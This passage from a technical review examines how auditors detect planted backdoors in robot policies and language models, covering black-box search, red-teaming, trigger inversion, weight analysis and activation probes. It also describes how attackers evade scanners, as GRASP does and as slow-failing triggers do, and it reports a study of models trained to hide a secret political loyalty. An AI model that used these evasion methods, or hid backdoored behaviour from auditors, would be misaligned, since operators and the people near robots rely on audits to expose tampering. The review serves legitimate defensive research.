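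Zhao and colleagues search a larger space, in which 25 numbers set the positions of the objects, the camera and the lamp, and the colours of the table and reflections. Their algorithm proposes eight scenes at a time, runs the robot four times in each, and moves towards scenes with more failures. It also favours scenes that produce unfamiliar activations near the policy's output, so that it does not keep finding the same weakness. This requires some access to the inside of the model, so a strictly black-box auditor would have to measure variety differently, for example from the camera images. One policy, π0.5, succeeded in 98.4% of standard trials but in only 38% of trials in a set of scenes that the search found.

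An auditor would have to change the algorithm's scoring, which gives zero to any scene in which all four runs fail because Zhao and colleagues want scenes the robot can learn to handle. A trigger that works 98% of the time would make all four runs fail in 92% of cases, so the search would usually discard the scenes an auditor needs. An auditor could instead sample widely and keep every scene, but ordinary failures could then hide the triggered ones. When the researchers drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, the policy π0-FAST failed so consistently that none of 800 scenes gave a mix of successes and failures, so triggered failures would not stand out.

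Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates it for physical danger, without access to the model's internals. The method records where the gripper travels in normal runs, places a hazardous object such as a knife there, and after each run moves the object closer to where the gripper passed or closed. Within ten adjustments, six VLA models behaved unsafely in 64.9% to 95.5% of trials. In a small check on real Franka arms, the rate was above 80%.

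An auditor could borrow the placement method, since a suspected trigger object is more likely to matter where the camera sees it and the gripper reaches it. But the policies tested this way were ordinary ones with no known backdoor, and they picked up knives anyway. A robot that picks up a knife during an audit has a safety problem that the operator should fix, but the behaviour is weak evidence of tampering. For better evidence, the auditor has to run the same scene without the suspected trigger, and preferably also with an untampered model of the same type.

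### AI auditors that can only ask questions

Language models can now plan and run such experiments themselves. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used GPT-6 Astra as the auditor. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts recorded in a large trial, made three copies of each, and planted one flaw in every copy. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an abrupt jump in risk at, for example, a certain age. The auditor could write code to request predictions for any invented patient, but it could not see inside the models and was not told that flaws had been planted.

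The auditor examined each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the weakest reversed effect. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the auditor listed the planted flaw first among the problems it found. A typical run took 16 minutes.

The lists were long, though, and 60% of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check by program failed a check set in advance. Most of those described something real but small, while 15% of all the checkable reports matched nothing that they could find in the model. The AI auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models, so a buyer who rejected every model with a reported problem would have had a false-alarm rate of 88%. A conventional script did slightly better than the AI and found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw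 to look for. The AI's instructions also named those three kinds, so its result does not show what it would find without that hint.

These flaws were easy to find by chance compared with a robot's trigger. The rarest changed the predictions for 1% of patients, so by the formula above, a random sample of 300 patients would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor could also change one named fact about a patient at a time. A robot policy instead takes in images, and a single 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the size OpenVLA uses, contains about 150,000 unnamed numbers. Each trial of the policy also takes seconds or minutes, whereas a clinical model can score thousands of patients almost at once.

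Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested behaviour that is much better hidden. They trained language models of three sizes to encourage extreme and harmful acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already seemed inclined towards such acts. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations with such users, and almost never with other users or for other politicians.

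The researchers then varied what the auditor knew and tried five questioning techniques, including asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. An auditor who knew only that models can have secret loyalties detected nothing with any technique. Knowing which kind of user set off the behaviour made no difference. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on the medium-sized model, while most other combinations of technique and model succeeded in 10% of attempts or fewer. Each figure comes from only 30 responses, so by the rule of three a result of zero is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10%.

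Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that conducts whole conversations. Its scores reliably separated the trained models from untrained ones only when it was given both the politician and the kind of user. Even then, when the researchers read the conversations themselves, they found the behaviour in 40% to 50% of those with the three trained models, but also in 70% of those with the smallest untrained model, which simply went along with extreme requests. They suggest trying every plausible combination of beneficiary and condition and comparing the results with controls, but admit that this quickly becomes too expensive. At their 20 conversations per combination, 100 people and 100 conditions would take 200,000 conversations.

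Neither experiment involved a robot. The approach could apply most directly to planners, which take and produce text, so an AI auditor can question them with almost no effort. A policy that outputs only movements cannot answer questions, so the auditor would have to design scenes to test it in a simulator. The effect of prior knowledge probably applies to both. An operator who has thought about who might want to cause harm, and how, can ask the auditor to "find out what makes this gripper open while it is carrying something", which is a far narrower task than "find anything wrong".

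### The argument over black-box access

The trial counts support a general claim by Casper and colleagues that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Queries can reveal a failure by producing it, but to argue that none exists, an auditor has to look inside the model and gain some understanding of what it computes for whole classes of inputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users according to their politics. To argue that it doesn't, a black-box auditor can only collect conversations in which it did not. Finding that the model's internal activity holds no information about the user's politics would be stronger evidence.

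They also argue that the choice of queries biases the result, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw. A supplier of tampered robot software would have a strong incentive to do this. They consider many black-box search methods inefficient substitutes for white-box ones, because the methods use many queries to estimate gradients that an auditor with full access could obtain directly.

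Liu and Yang's earlier work, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), provides the best evidence on the other side. On simulated clinical networks with up to 38,401 weights, language models with a calculation tool did as well without seeing the weights as with them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that AI agents investigating much larger models also gained no clear advantage from current white-box tools such as activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that thorough analysis of large networks remains an open problem.

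Studies that compare tools in this way usually rely on planted behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, gives one agent different black-box and white-box tools to investigate models with hidden behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that such results can vary a lot with how the researchers trained the behaviour in, and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The concern about natural behaviour is smaller for backdoors, since an attacker plants them too, but the concern about training methods applies in full because nobody knows how a real attacker would train a backdoor.

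The two sides are mostly describing different flaws. The clinical networks were about 50,000 times smaller than a policy with two billion weights, and every flaw in the stroke study affected at least one patient in 100. When ordinary experiments can reach a flaw that easily, seeing the weights adds little. Casper and colleagues are concerned with flaws that ordinary experiments don't reach, such as a deliberately chosen trigger, and for those their argument is stronger. They show that queries are insufficient, but they leave open whether full access would be sufficient, and for some backdoors it provably is not.

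Whichever side of this argument is right, trials from outside are also useful for checking suspicions raised by examining the model's internals. A suspicious pattern in the weights, or a candidate trigger found by gradient-based optimisation, may be harmless. The suspicion is confirmed if the robot reaches for the knife when a tester presents the candidate and goes back to making coffee when the tester removes it.

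## Searching for the trigger by optimisation

An auditor with white-box access can search for a trigger directly instead of waiting for one to turn up in a trial. Trigger inversion starts from a misbehaviour, such as labelling everything a knife, and uses the network's gradients to find a small change to the input that would cause it. If one tiny change causes the misbehaviour in nearly every scene, somebody may have trained that response into the network. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, where it works well, but have had much less success with robot policies.

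### The smallest patch that changes the answer

The best-known version is *Neural Cleanse*, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019. It applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. The paper's opening example is a face recogniser that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol is in the picture.

Suppose that a robot's perception module sorts photographs of kitchen objects into seven classes, and that the auditor has a few dozen ordinary photographs. The auditor picks one class, say "knife", and looks for a patch that turns every photograph into a knife. Two sets of numbers describe the patch. The mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (replace it), and the pattern Δ gives the replacement colours. If x is the original photograph, the altered one is

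x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

An optimiser starts from random values of m and Δ and adjusts them to make the following total as small as possible, averaged over all the photographs:

loss(f(x′), knife) + λ × |m|

The first term is large when the network f does not classify the image as a knife. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers, and λ sets the weight given to the patch's size. The optimiser adjusts λ during the search so that the patch shrinks but still causes that classification on nearly all the photographs. The auditor then repeats the search for the other six classes.

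Making an untampered network classify a mug as a knife usually takes a large patch, because the patch has to override everything that makes the mug look like a mug. A planted trigger bypasses those features, so the patch for the attacker's chosen class can be about as small as the trigger.

To decide what counts as abnormally small, Neural Cleanse compares the classes with one another. Say the patches for six classes cover 88, 96, 99, 102, 105 and 110 pixels, and the knife patch covers 41. The median is 99. The distances from it are 11, 3, 0, 3, 6, 11 and 58, and their median is 6. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this figure comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve, and gives 8.9. The anomaly index of the knife patch is then

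|41 − 99| / 8.9 ≈ 6.5

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median. No other class here has an index above 1.3. The test uses medians because one extreme value hardly changes them. If it used the mean and standard deviation, the knife patch would itself increase the standard deviation and would be only about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean.

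### How well it works on classifiers and planners

Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. One team's inversion methods reached an AUC of 0.90 or more in all 12 rounds for which the programme's final report lists them. (The same list includes a perfect 1.00 for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The method behind that score does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger, so it says little about inversion on robots.)

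The main drawback is computing time. Neural Cleanse needs a separate optimisation for every class, and the search is much larger for object detectors, which label many boxes in each image. Older scanners took an average of 50 hours per object detector in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner built for these networks, drops unpromising candidates early and finishes in a few hundred seconds. It was right on 94% of 594 models, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. Many robots use object detectors for perception, and an auditor can probably scan those detectors in a reasonable time.

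These methods find only the kinds of trigger they look for. Searching for a small mask suits a sticker, but Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that earlier methods miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. For a robot, a coloured lamp might produce such a change. Their alternative, FeatureRE, also searches the network's internal activations, and Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93%. TIJO, another TrojAI method, looks for a patch and a word together. It raised AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on models that answer questions about images and whose backdoors need both triggers at once, as BackdoorVLA does. But TIJO works through a list of every possible answer, and a VLA model has no such list.

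Reese and colleagues add that inversion can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same result, as MuTRAP's 20 trigger words do. An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade this search. Researchers in the programme built one such attack, GRASP, to test their own methods. It changes how the network responds near the trigger, and it bypassed gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

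Planners pose a different problem, because an optimiser cannot change a word in small steps as it can a pixel's colour. One solution is to give the network a weighted mixture of every word in its vocabulary and gradually force the weights onto a single word. This worked well on the smaller language models in TrojAI's earlier rounds. But *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) objects that the earlier inversion methods it reviews were never shown to find the real triggers.

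The score often gives the search no guidance. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes searches on backdoored language models that changed a candidate trigger step by step and kept the changes that improved the score. None of them recovered the trigger, because the score hardly changed until the candidate already resembled it. But when the researchers included the true trigger in a list of 192 candidates, it ranked first on every tampered model. This kind of search is therefore useful for checking a suspected trigger, but not for discovering an unknown one.

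BAIT, the scanner that won TrojAI's language-model rounds, avoids the problem by searching for the hidden output instead. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every word in the vocabulary as that first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence across many unrelated requests. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for the trigger and the output together.

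This approach might suit the kitchen planner that Al Nahian and colleagues attacked. If the auditor starts the answer to an ordinary request with "find the knife" and the planner repeatedly continues with "cut the hand", the auditor has found the harmful plan without knowing the trigger word. Reese and colleagues report results for general language models, not robot planners. The method also relies on the harmful text being much the same each time, so a planner that adapted the harm to each request would be harder to catch.

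### Why policies are harder

A robot policy outputs actions, so the search has no list of classes to try as targets. OpenVLA, for example, outputs seven numbers at each step: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. *TMT* notes that a triggered policy's output can also vary over time and between states. A robot hijacked into carrying off a box moves left or right depending on where the box is, so no single movement can serve as the target of the search.

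The gripper command has only two values, open and closed, so an auditor could search for the smallest patch that forces each one. The anomaly index could not single out an unusually small patch, though, because two sizes are always equally far from their median. Both patches get an index of 0.67, however small one of them is. The auditor would need some other standard of what is normal, such as the patch sizes for untampered policies of the same type.

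Searching for a trigger is also harder when the harm builds up over many movements, as in BadVLA or SilentDrift, than in a classifier, where the wrong label appears as soon as the image goes in. Finding a patch that makes the gripper miss a mug requires working out how a change in the current image alters the arm's position, and through it every later image. Gradients through the policy network alone are not enough, because the effect also depends on the physics of the arm and the mug.

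A search over image patches also cannot find a trigger that is a sequence of past actions or an altered starting pose like Guo and colleagues'. But a pose should be easier to find than a patch in one respect, because it is described by six joint angles, while a small camera image has about 150,000 numbers. An auditor who thought of poses could search over the angles in a simulator, but it would be hard to tell a planted response from the ordinary failures that an awkward starting position causes.

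### An opponent trained to make the robot fail

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids several of these problems for agents that compete in simulated games. Two ant-like or human-like figures race to opposite finish lines, wrestle, or play a game in which one tries to block the other from crossing a line. The trigger is a sequence of movements by the opponent, 25 steps long by default. A tampered agent that sees it soon falls over or otherwise loses.

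PolicyCleanse trains a new opponent by reinforcement learning and rewards it whenever the agent under test does badly. The opponent acts for 10 steps (40 in the ant game) and then stands still for 50 while the auditor watches the agent's score, because a triggered agent does not fail at once. A humanoid agent counts as triggered if it falls. For the ants, the method compares the agent's total score with its scores against an opponent that never moves, using the same median test as Neural Cleanse but with a stricter cut-off of 4.

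The search's success depends partly on how the game starts, so PolicyCleanse repeats the search from many random starts. Guo, Li and colleagues tested 50 tampered and 50 clean agents for each of four combinations of game and body, and they report 100% accuracy within 2,500 rounds of training. A run of that length took about six hours on a consumer graphics card, though the first working trigger usually appeared in under three hours.

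Despite the perfect score, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. This bound comes from applying the rule of three to 50 clean agents in a game with no false alarms. For some of the ants, the search succeeded from as few as 11.6% of random starts, so an auditor would need about 25 starts for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. Guo, Li and colleagues report that three starts caught every tampered agent in one experiment, so most of the backdoors were presumably much easier to set off.

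PolicyCleanse works without the agent's weights, but it needs a simulator and the score at every step. It also depends on the backdoor responding to another agent's movements and making its victim fail quickly. When Guo, Li and colleagues built an attack to evade their own method, they made the triggered agent fail more slowly, and PolicyCleanse did not detect it. This change also made the attack much weaker. In three of the four settings, the tampered agents failed hardly more often than clean ones, so the researchers think an attacker would have little reason to use it.

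That reassurance may not carry over to robots. The games end when a figure falls or loses, but a robot could do what the attacker wants by slowly drifting off course or competently picking up the wrong box. Training an adversary could still be useful. In a simulator, the adversary could control a bystander's movements, the arrangement of objects or the starting pose, and be rewarded for causing a specific harm, such as a dropped load. Like other searches for failures in simulation, this would also find many ordinary weaknesses.

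### An attempt on a VLA model

The first version of the DropVLA paper, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *TabVLA*, includes a proposal for inverting triggers in VLA models directly. It replaces the missing list of classes with a comparison between two policies. The auditor gives the same altered image and instruction to the suspect policy and to a clean one, and searches for the small visual change that makes their actions differ most. The measure of disagreement is

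D = (1/d) × Σ (bⱼ − cⱼ)²

where b is the suspect policy's action, c is the clean policy's action, and d is the number of values in each, seven for OpenVLA. Penalties keep the change small, faint and in one place. The researchers also had to replace the last step of the policy, which picks one of a fixed set of values for each part of the movement, with a smooth approximation, because gradients cannot pass through a hard choice.

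Suppose every value runs from −1 to 1 and the trigger only switches the gripper from closed (1) to open (−1). Then D is 2²/7, or about 0.57. If the trigger instead shifts all seven values by 0.02, as a slow drift might, D is 0.0004. Two separately trained policies could easily differ by more than that on an ordinary image, so D is much better for detecting a sudden forced action than a gradual one. Even the forced opening would be detectable only in images where the gripper is holding something.

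Xu, Zheng and colleagues report that preliminary trials of the method gave no stable, accurate reconstructions, and they could not tell whether the engineering or the approach itself was at fault. Their other results suggest that the search has to cover the whole image, because a trigger's effect does not fade smoothly with distance from its original position. The red dot almost never worked in the centre, but it opened the gripper in 85.5% of trials when placed in the opposite corner.

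The need for a clean policy is also a problem. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* remarks that anyone who has a clean model for the job could use it instead. The objection is fair, though an auditor might have a clean model that is good enough for comparison but not for the job itself, such as an older release or one trained for a related task.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working scanner that tests VLA models for backdoors before deployment. Recent defences instead monitor the robot while it runs. *TrustVLA* (2026), for example, assumes that the user has already deployed a downloaded model, and focuses on compact visual triggers such as patches and objects. An auditor can use trigger inversion on a robot's perception module and perhaps on its planner, but has no proven way to use it on the policy.

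### Triggers that nobody can read

Even when a search succeeds, the auditor may not recognise what it has found. In a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine-learning security, entrants had to find triggers in five language models. Each model normally refused harmful requests but complied when the request ended with its trigger, a secret string. One model's trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant. The most effective string anyone found for that model was "primitiveVigentDragakh" (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). It lowered the average safety score of the model's answers from 2.7 to −7.0, while the real trigger lowered it to −12.0.

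Only one of the 12 entries recovered a trigger exactly ("ILoveAppleJuice"). The same entrant recovered all of another except its final exclamation mark, partly by guessing which English words would complete the fragments. The organisers had told everyone that some triggers were readable English. The two best entries also compared the five models to find words that each model had learned to treat unusually. Rando and colleagues warn that an auditor is unlikely to have such a set of closely related models.

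For the apple-juice model, another team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. Filtering out this string would leave the attacker's trigger working. The string proves that the model has a serious weakness, but nobody could tell from reading it whether an attacker had planted anything.

Images are somewhat easier to interpret. For *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. They showed people reconstructions from various tools and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse, helped people little.

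In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report better results from a follow-up competition. Two of the five entries identified all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). An attacker might use such objects against a household robot. However, the entrants knew which wrong label each trigger produced, and both successful methods used an untampered network for comparison. Triggers that changed the style of the whole image remained hard for people to identify.

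The auditor can still test a pattern on the robot when nobody can tell what object it represents. But if the operator learns only that a certain smear of colours makes the arm drop things, they will not know which object to keep out of the room.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

The search sometimes finds a natural trojan, a shortcut the network picked up from its data, instead of a planted trigger. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) points out that untampered data and normal training settings can produce one. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that associates football pitches with schools in aerial photographs, which could let an adversary disguise a military base by building a pitch on it.

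These shortcuts are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor, in language models as well as image classifiers. *EX-RAY* (2021) reported that in one early TrojAI round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. If 1% of models had a planted backdoor, and a scanner caught 80% of those but also flagged 40% of clean models, only about one flagged model in 50 would have a planted backdoor.

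*EX-RAY* tries to separate planted triggers from natural features by checking whether the pattern is a real difference between two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, a patch that turns one into the other by changing the nose is natural, but one that uses an unrelated yellow square is suspicious. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, according to Reese and colleagues. The check needs pairs of classes, so it would have to be redesigned for a policy.

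How reliably a trigger works is another clue to whether it was planted. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers searched for adversarial patches in clean and tampered classifiers of street signs. After they set aside patches that rediscovered a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The test favoured attackers, because the triggers were digital and TrojAI had designed them to be reliable. An auditor who dismissed everything below 80% as natural would have missed DropVLA's blue cube, which worked in only a fifth of trials on a real arm.

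Whether a natural trojan is a false alarm depends on what the operator wants to know. *EX-RAY* treats it as one, arguing that such weaknesses are inevitable, that the model's makers are not to blame, and that users can keep the model and take precautions. That is reasonable if the audit is meant to decide whether a supplier is trustworthy, since accusing the supplier of sabotage would be unfair. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* instead compares natural backdoors to vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which an engineer would want to fix even though they are accidental.

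For a robot that works near people, the second view is more useful. If seeing a blue mug makes the arm swing towards whoever is standing beside it, the operator has to deal with that response whether or not anyone planted it. The auditor should report how reliably the pattern causes harm separately from any evidence that someone planted it. Reliable harm can justify keeping the robot switched off, while evidence of planting affects whether to trust anything else from the same supplier.

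## Examining weights and internal activity

An auditor searching for a trigger has to guess what the hidden behaviour looks like. With white-box access, the auditor can also study the model's weights, or its activations as it runs. Both approaches have worked well on small networks, but nobody has yet shown that either can detect a backdoor in a current robot policy before deployment.

### Telling models apart by their weights

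Planting a backdoor changes a network's weights, and the changes may leave a statistical trace even when no single weight looks odd. Reese and colleagues describe several TrojAI teams' methods for finding that trace. The auditor collects many networks, some clean and some with known backdoors, and computes summary statistics for each layer. These include the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The auditor then trains a standard machine-learning classifier to recognise which combinations of these statistics indicate a backdoor. To judge a new model, the auditor computes the same statistics and runs the classifier on them, without having to run the model on any images.

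A more direct version uses the weights themselves. If t is the list of a network's weights, the classifier estimates

P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·t + c))

where v holds one number for each weight, showing how strongly that weight points to a backdoor, and c is a constant. The classifier learns both from the known models.

The order of the list is a problem because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, with all their connections, moves their weights to different places in the list but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Two networks trained from different random starts could have the weights (0.7, −0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.7, −0.2) and behave identically. Sorting turns both lists into (−0.2, 0.4, 0.7).

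Sorting the weights raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers trained from scratch, but it discards each weight's original position. In another TrojAI test, the networks typically started from pretrained models, so their neurons were presumably still in matching positions, and sorting lowered the AUC for one architecture from 0.98 to 0.81. Many robot policies are built from a few public base models, so an auditor would probably get better results without sorting, unless the attacker has deliberately shuffled the neurons.

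The table gives AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for both versions, alongside the best other result they list for the same models.

| Type of model | Layer statistics | Weights used directly | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning agents, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
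| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The reinforcement-learning agents are the closest of these to robot policies, but they act in simple simulated worlds and are far simpler than a VLA model. The object detectors are closer to something a robot would use, and the direct method did little better than guessing on them.

### Why the method needs so many models

The TrojAI datasets used to test the direct method contained between 120 and 288 models each. Smaller collections are risky because a large network has so many weights that some will differ between clean and backdoored models by coincidence. If an auditor has ten clean and ten backdoored policies with seven billion weights each, a weight unrelated to the backdoor will separate the two groups perfectly about once in 92,000 times, which gives about 76,000 misleading weights. With 100 models in each group, perfect coincidences practically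 disappear, though weaker ones remain. The TrojAI team reduced the problem by keeping only the 25 most informative blocks of weights and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

The method needs fewer training models when the networks are small. For simple classifiers of clothing images, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95, and the method still worked when the test models had a different trigger from the training models.

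A robot maker would have to build such a collection for its own type of policy and plant backdoors in about half of it. At one day per training run, 200 policies would take more than six months on a single machine. The classifier would also learn only from the kinds of backdoor the maker thought to plant. A company that fine-tunes one downloaded policy for one warehouse is unlikely to do this, although a base-model developer or a public testing body could.

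Backdoors are also harder to detect in larger models. When one TrojAI team kept the dataset and the trigger fixed, detection became less accurate as the networks grew. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network can produce a strong effect from many tiny changes. If a backdoor needs to shift a neuron's input by 1, it can change 100 weights by 0.01 each or 10,000 weights by 0.0001 each. The smaller changes are much harder to distinguish from the ordinary differences between training runs. The researchers also caution that network size was not the only thing that varied, since larger models give the classifier more numbers to learn from and different architectures are not strictly comparable.

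Spare capacity makes this worse, because a network much larger than its task requires has room for other behaviour. A policy with billions of weights that only moves boxes from one shelf to another may be close to the worst case for this method.

One TrojAI check can work with few or no reference models, but only on classifiers. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes everything look like a knife, the knife row has to respond to a much wider range of inputs than the others, so its weights tend to have an unusually large sum. Suppose the sums for seven classes are 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 21. Dixon's Q test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range, which gives 8/11, or 0.73. If the largest sum were 14, the result would be only 0.25. This could be a low-compute check for a robot's perception module, but not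 for a policy that outputs continuous movements, because it has no such rows.

Even a correct alarm from weight analysis has limited use, because it gives a probability but doesn't identify the trigger, so a supplier can dispute it. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis for quick screening and trigger inversion to confirm what it flags, but trigger inversion does not yet work for robot policies.

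### Comparing with a trusted base model

A company that fine-tunes a public base model has something to compare the result with. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's,

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

removes everything the two have in common and leaves what the later training changed. The two models must share an ancestor, since otherwise their neurons will not line up. In TrojAI's tests, subtracting a reference model raised the direct method's AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models. It made no difference for the second group of reinforcement-learning agents.

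However, if an attacker planted a backdoor while the policy was being trained to pack boxes, ΔW would mix the backdoor's changes with those from learning the task. To separate them, an auditor would need to know how fine-tuning for that task changes the weights when there is no backdoor, which again requires reference models.

*TrustVLA* compares its own method with a weight-difference defence that tries to repair a tampered policy by resetting 20% of it. After the reset, BadVLA's attack success still averaged 99.9% across four sets of LIBERO tasks. The robot also completed 90.4% to 99.6% of its tasks without the trigger, so the reset apparently missed most of the parts that either normal performance or the backdoor depends on. INFUSE's average attack success fell to 60.1%, but ranged from 20.9% on one set of tasks to 98.9% on another.

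The experiment tested repair, not whether an auditor could have used the same differences to detect tampering with the policy. It does suggest that differences in weights are a poor guide to where a backdoor is. An operator who resets part of a suspicious model and finds that the model still works should not assume that the backdoor is gone.

The base model also has to be clean. If a customer's downloaded base model already contained the INFUSE backdoor, the backdoor would be in both models, and subtracting the base from the trained model would show only the effects of honest training.

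### Probing activations

Activations are easier to use than weights if the auditor has recordings of the backdoor at work. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which looks for a direction that separates two groups of activations. Let h be the list of activations at one point in the network. One way to build the probe is

w = (average h when the backdoor is active) − (average h when it is not)

score = w · h

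Suppose h has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) when the backdoor is active and (1, 2) when it is not. Then w is (2, −1). A new input with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4 and one with (1, 2) scores 0, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them.

Reese and colleagues tested such probes on 40 language models, many with several backdoors. They inserted each trigger at a random point in a text, cut off everything after it and recorded the activations at the last token. They counted the backdoor as active only if the model then produced the hidden response within 50 tokens. For comparison they used ordinary texts, some of which ended with only the last word of the trigger phrase, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising that word alone.

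The researchers trained a separate probe after every layer and took the best one for each backdoor. The mean best AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the hidden response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. For almost all the backdoors, probes after later layers did little better than the one after the fourth, which suggests that the model detects the trigger in its early layers.

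The gap between 0.998 and 0.865 may matter for robots. DropVLA's gripper opens almost as soon as the trigger appears, which resembles the easy case. A planner that waits until the sixth step to use the knife, or a policy that gradually drifts off course, may be closer to the hard case. This experiment can't confirm that, because the models produced text and the hidden responses were fixed phrases.

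A bigger problem for an audit is that training the probes required triggered examples, which an auditor would have only after finding the backdoor. The auditor could get examples by planting other backdoors in copies of the model, but the researchers trained a new probe for each backdoor and did not test whether a probe for one would detect another. Probes are more useful for checking a candidate trigger from a search, and monitors that track activations while the robot runs are based on related measurements.

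Another TrojAI method needs no trigger. It uses gradients on ordinary inputs to measure how strongly each part of a reinforcement-learning agent's observations pushes it towards or away from an action. In one simulated world, a clean agent's observations pushed it away from lava, but a backdoored agent's did not, even when the trigger was absent. A classifier trained on these measurements reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in a randomised version of the world without any tuning.

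This result is encouraging for robots because it suggests that a backdoor can distort how a policy treats danger in general. But the classifier had to learn from agents already known to be clean or backdoored. It also depended on the backdoor affecting a behaviour as basic as avoiding lava. A policy trained to drop a load when it sees a red dot might otherwise treat hazards normally.

### What researchers have found inside robot policies

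Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's activations represent. If an auditor could understand a policy well enough to see why it moves a robot's arm, they might be able to spot a hidden reason without an example of the triggered behaviour.

Single activations are hard to read because a network represents more things than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to untangle this. It rewrites a list of activations x as

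x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

where b is a constant, each u is a fixed direction called a feature, and each α says how active that feature is. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate reconstruction and penalises it for using many features at once. With luck, each feature then corresponds to one thing, such as "the gripper is near the bowl".

The technique has produced a fairly consistent picture of VLA models. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found features for basic movements, meanings and particular memorised training episodes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used a different method to find directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to how fast and which way the robot moves, and changed a robot's behaviour by adjusting them,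 in simulation and on a real UR5 arm. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 autoencoders on five VLA models and found 79 concepts related to movement, objects and space.

A feature may be active when the gripper closes without causing it to close. Researchers test for causation by steering, which means forcing a feature to a chosen value while the robot runs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 kinds of movement in OpenVLA, using a method for diagnosing failures called *MIND*. For 12 of them, the arm made the movement the feature was named for in at most 25% of steps without steering and at least 92% with one feature forced. Random features forced to the same strength did not steer the arm.

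In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found subtler effects in π0.5. Amplifying a single feature made the robot lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher, depending on the task, and the robot still completed every trial. So some features affect actions, and an auditor can check this directly.

### The case for optimism

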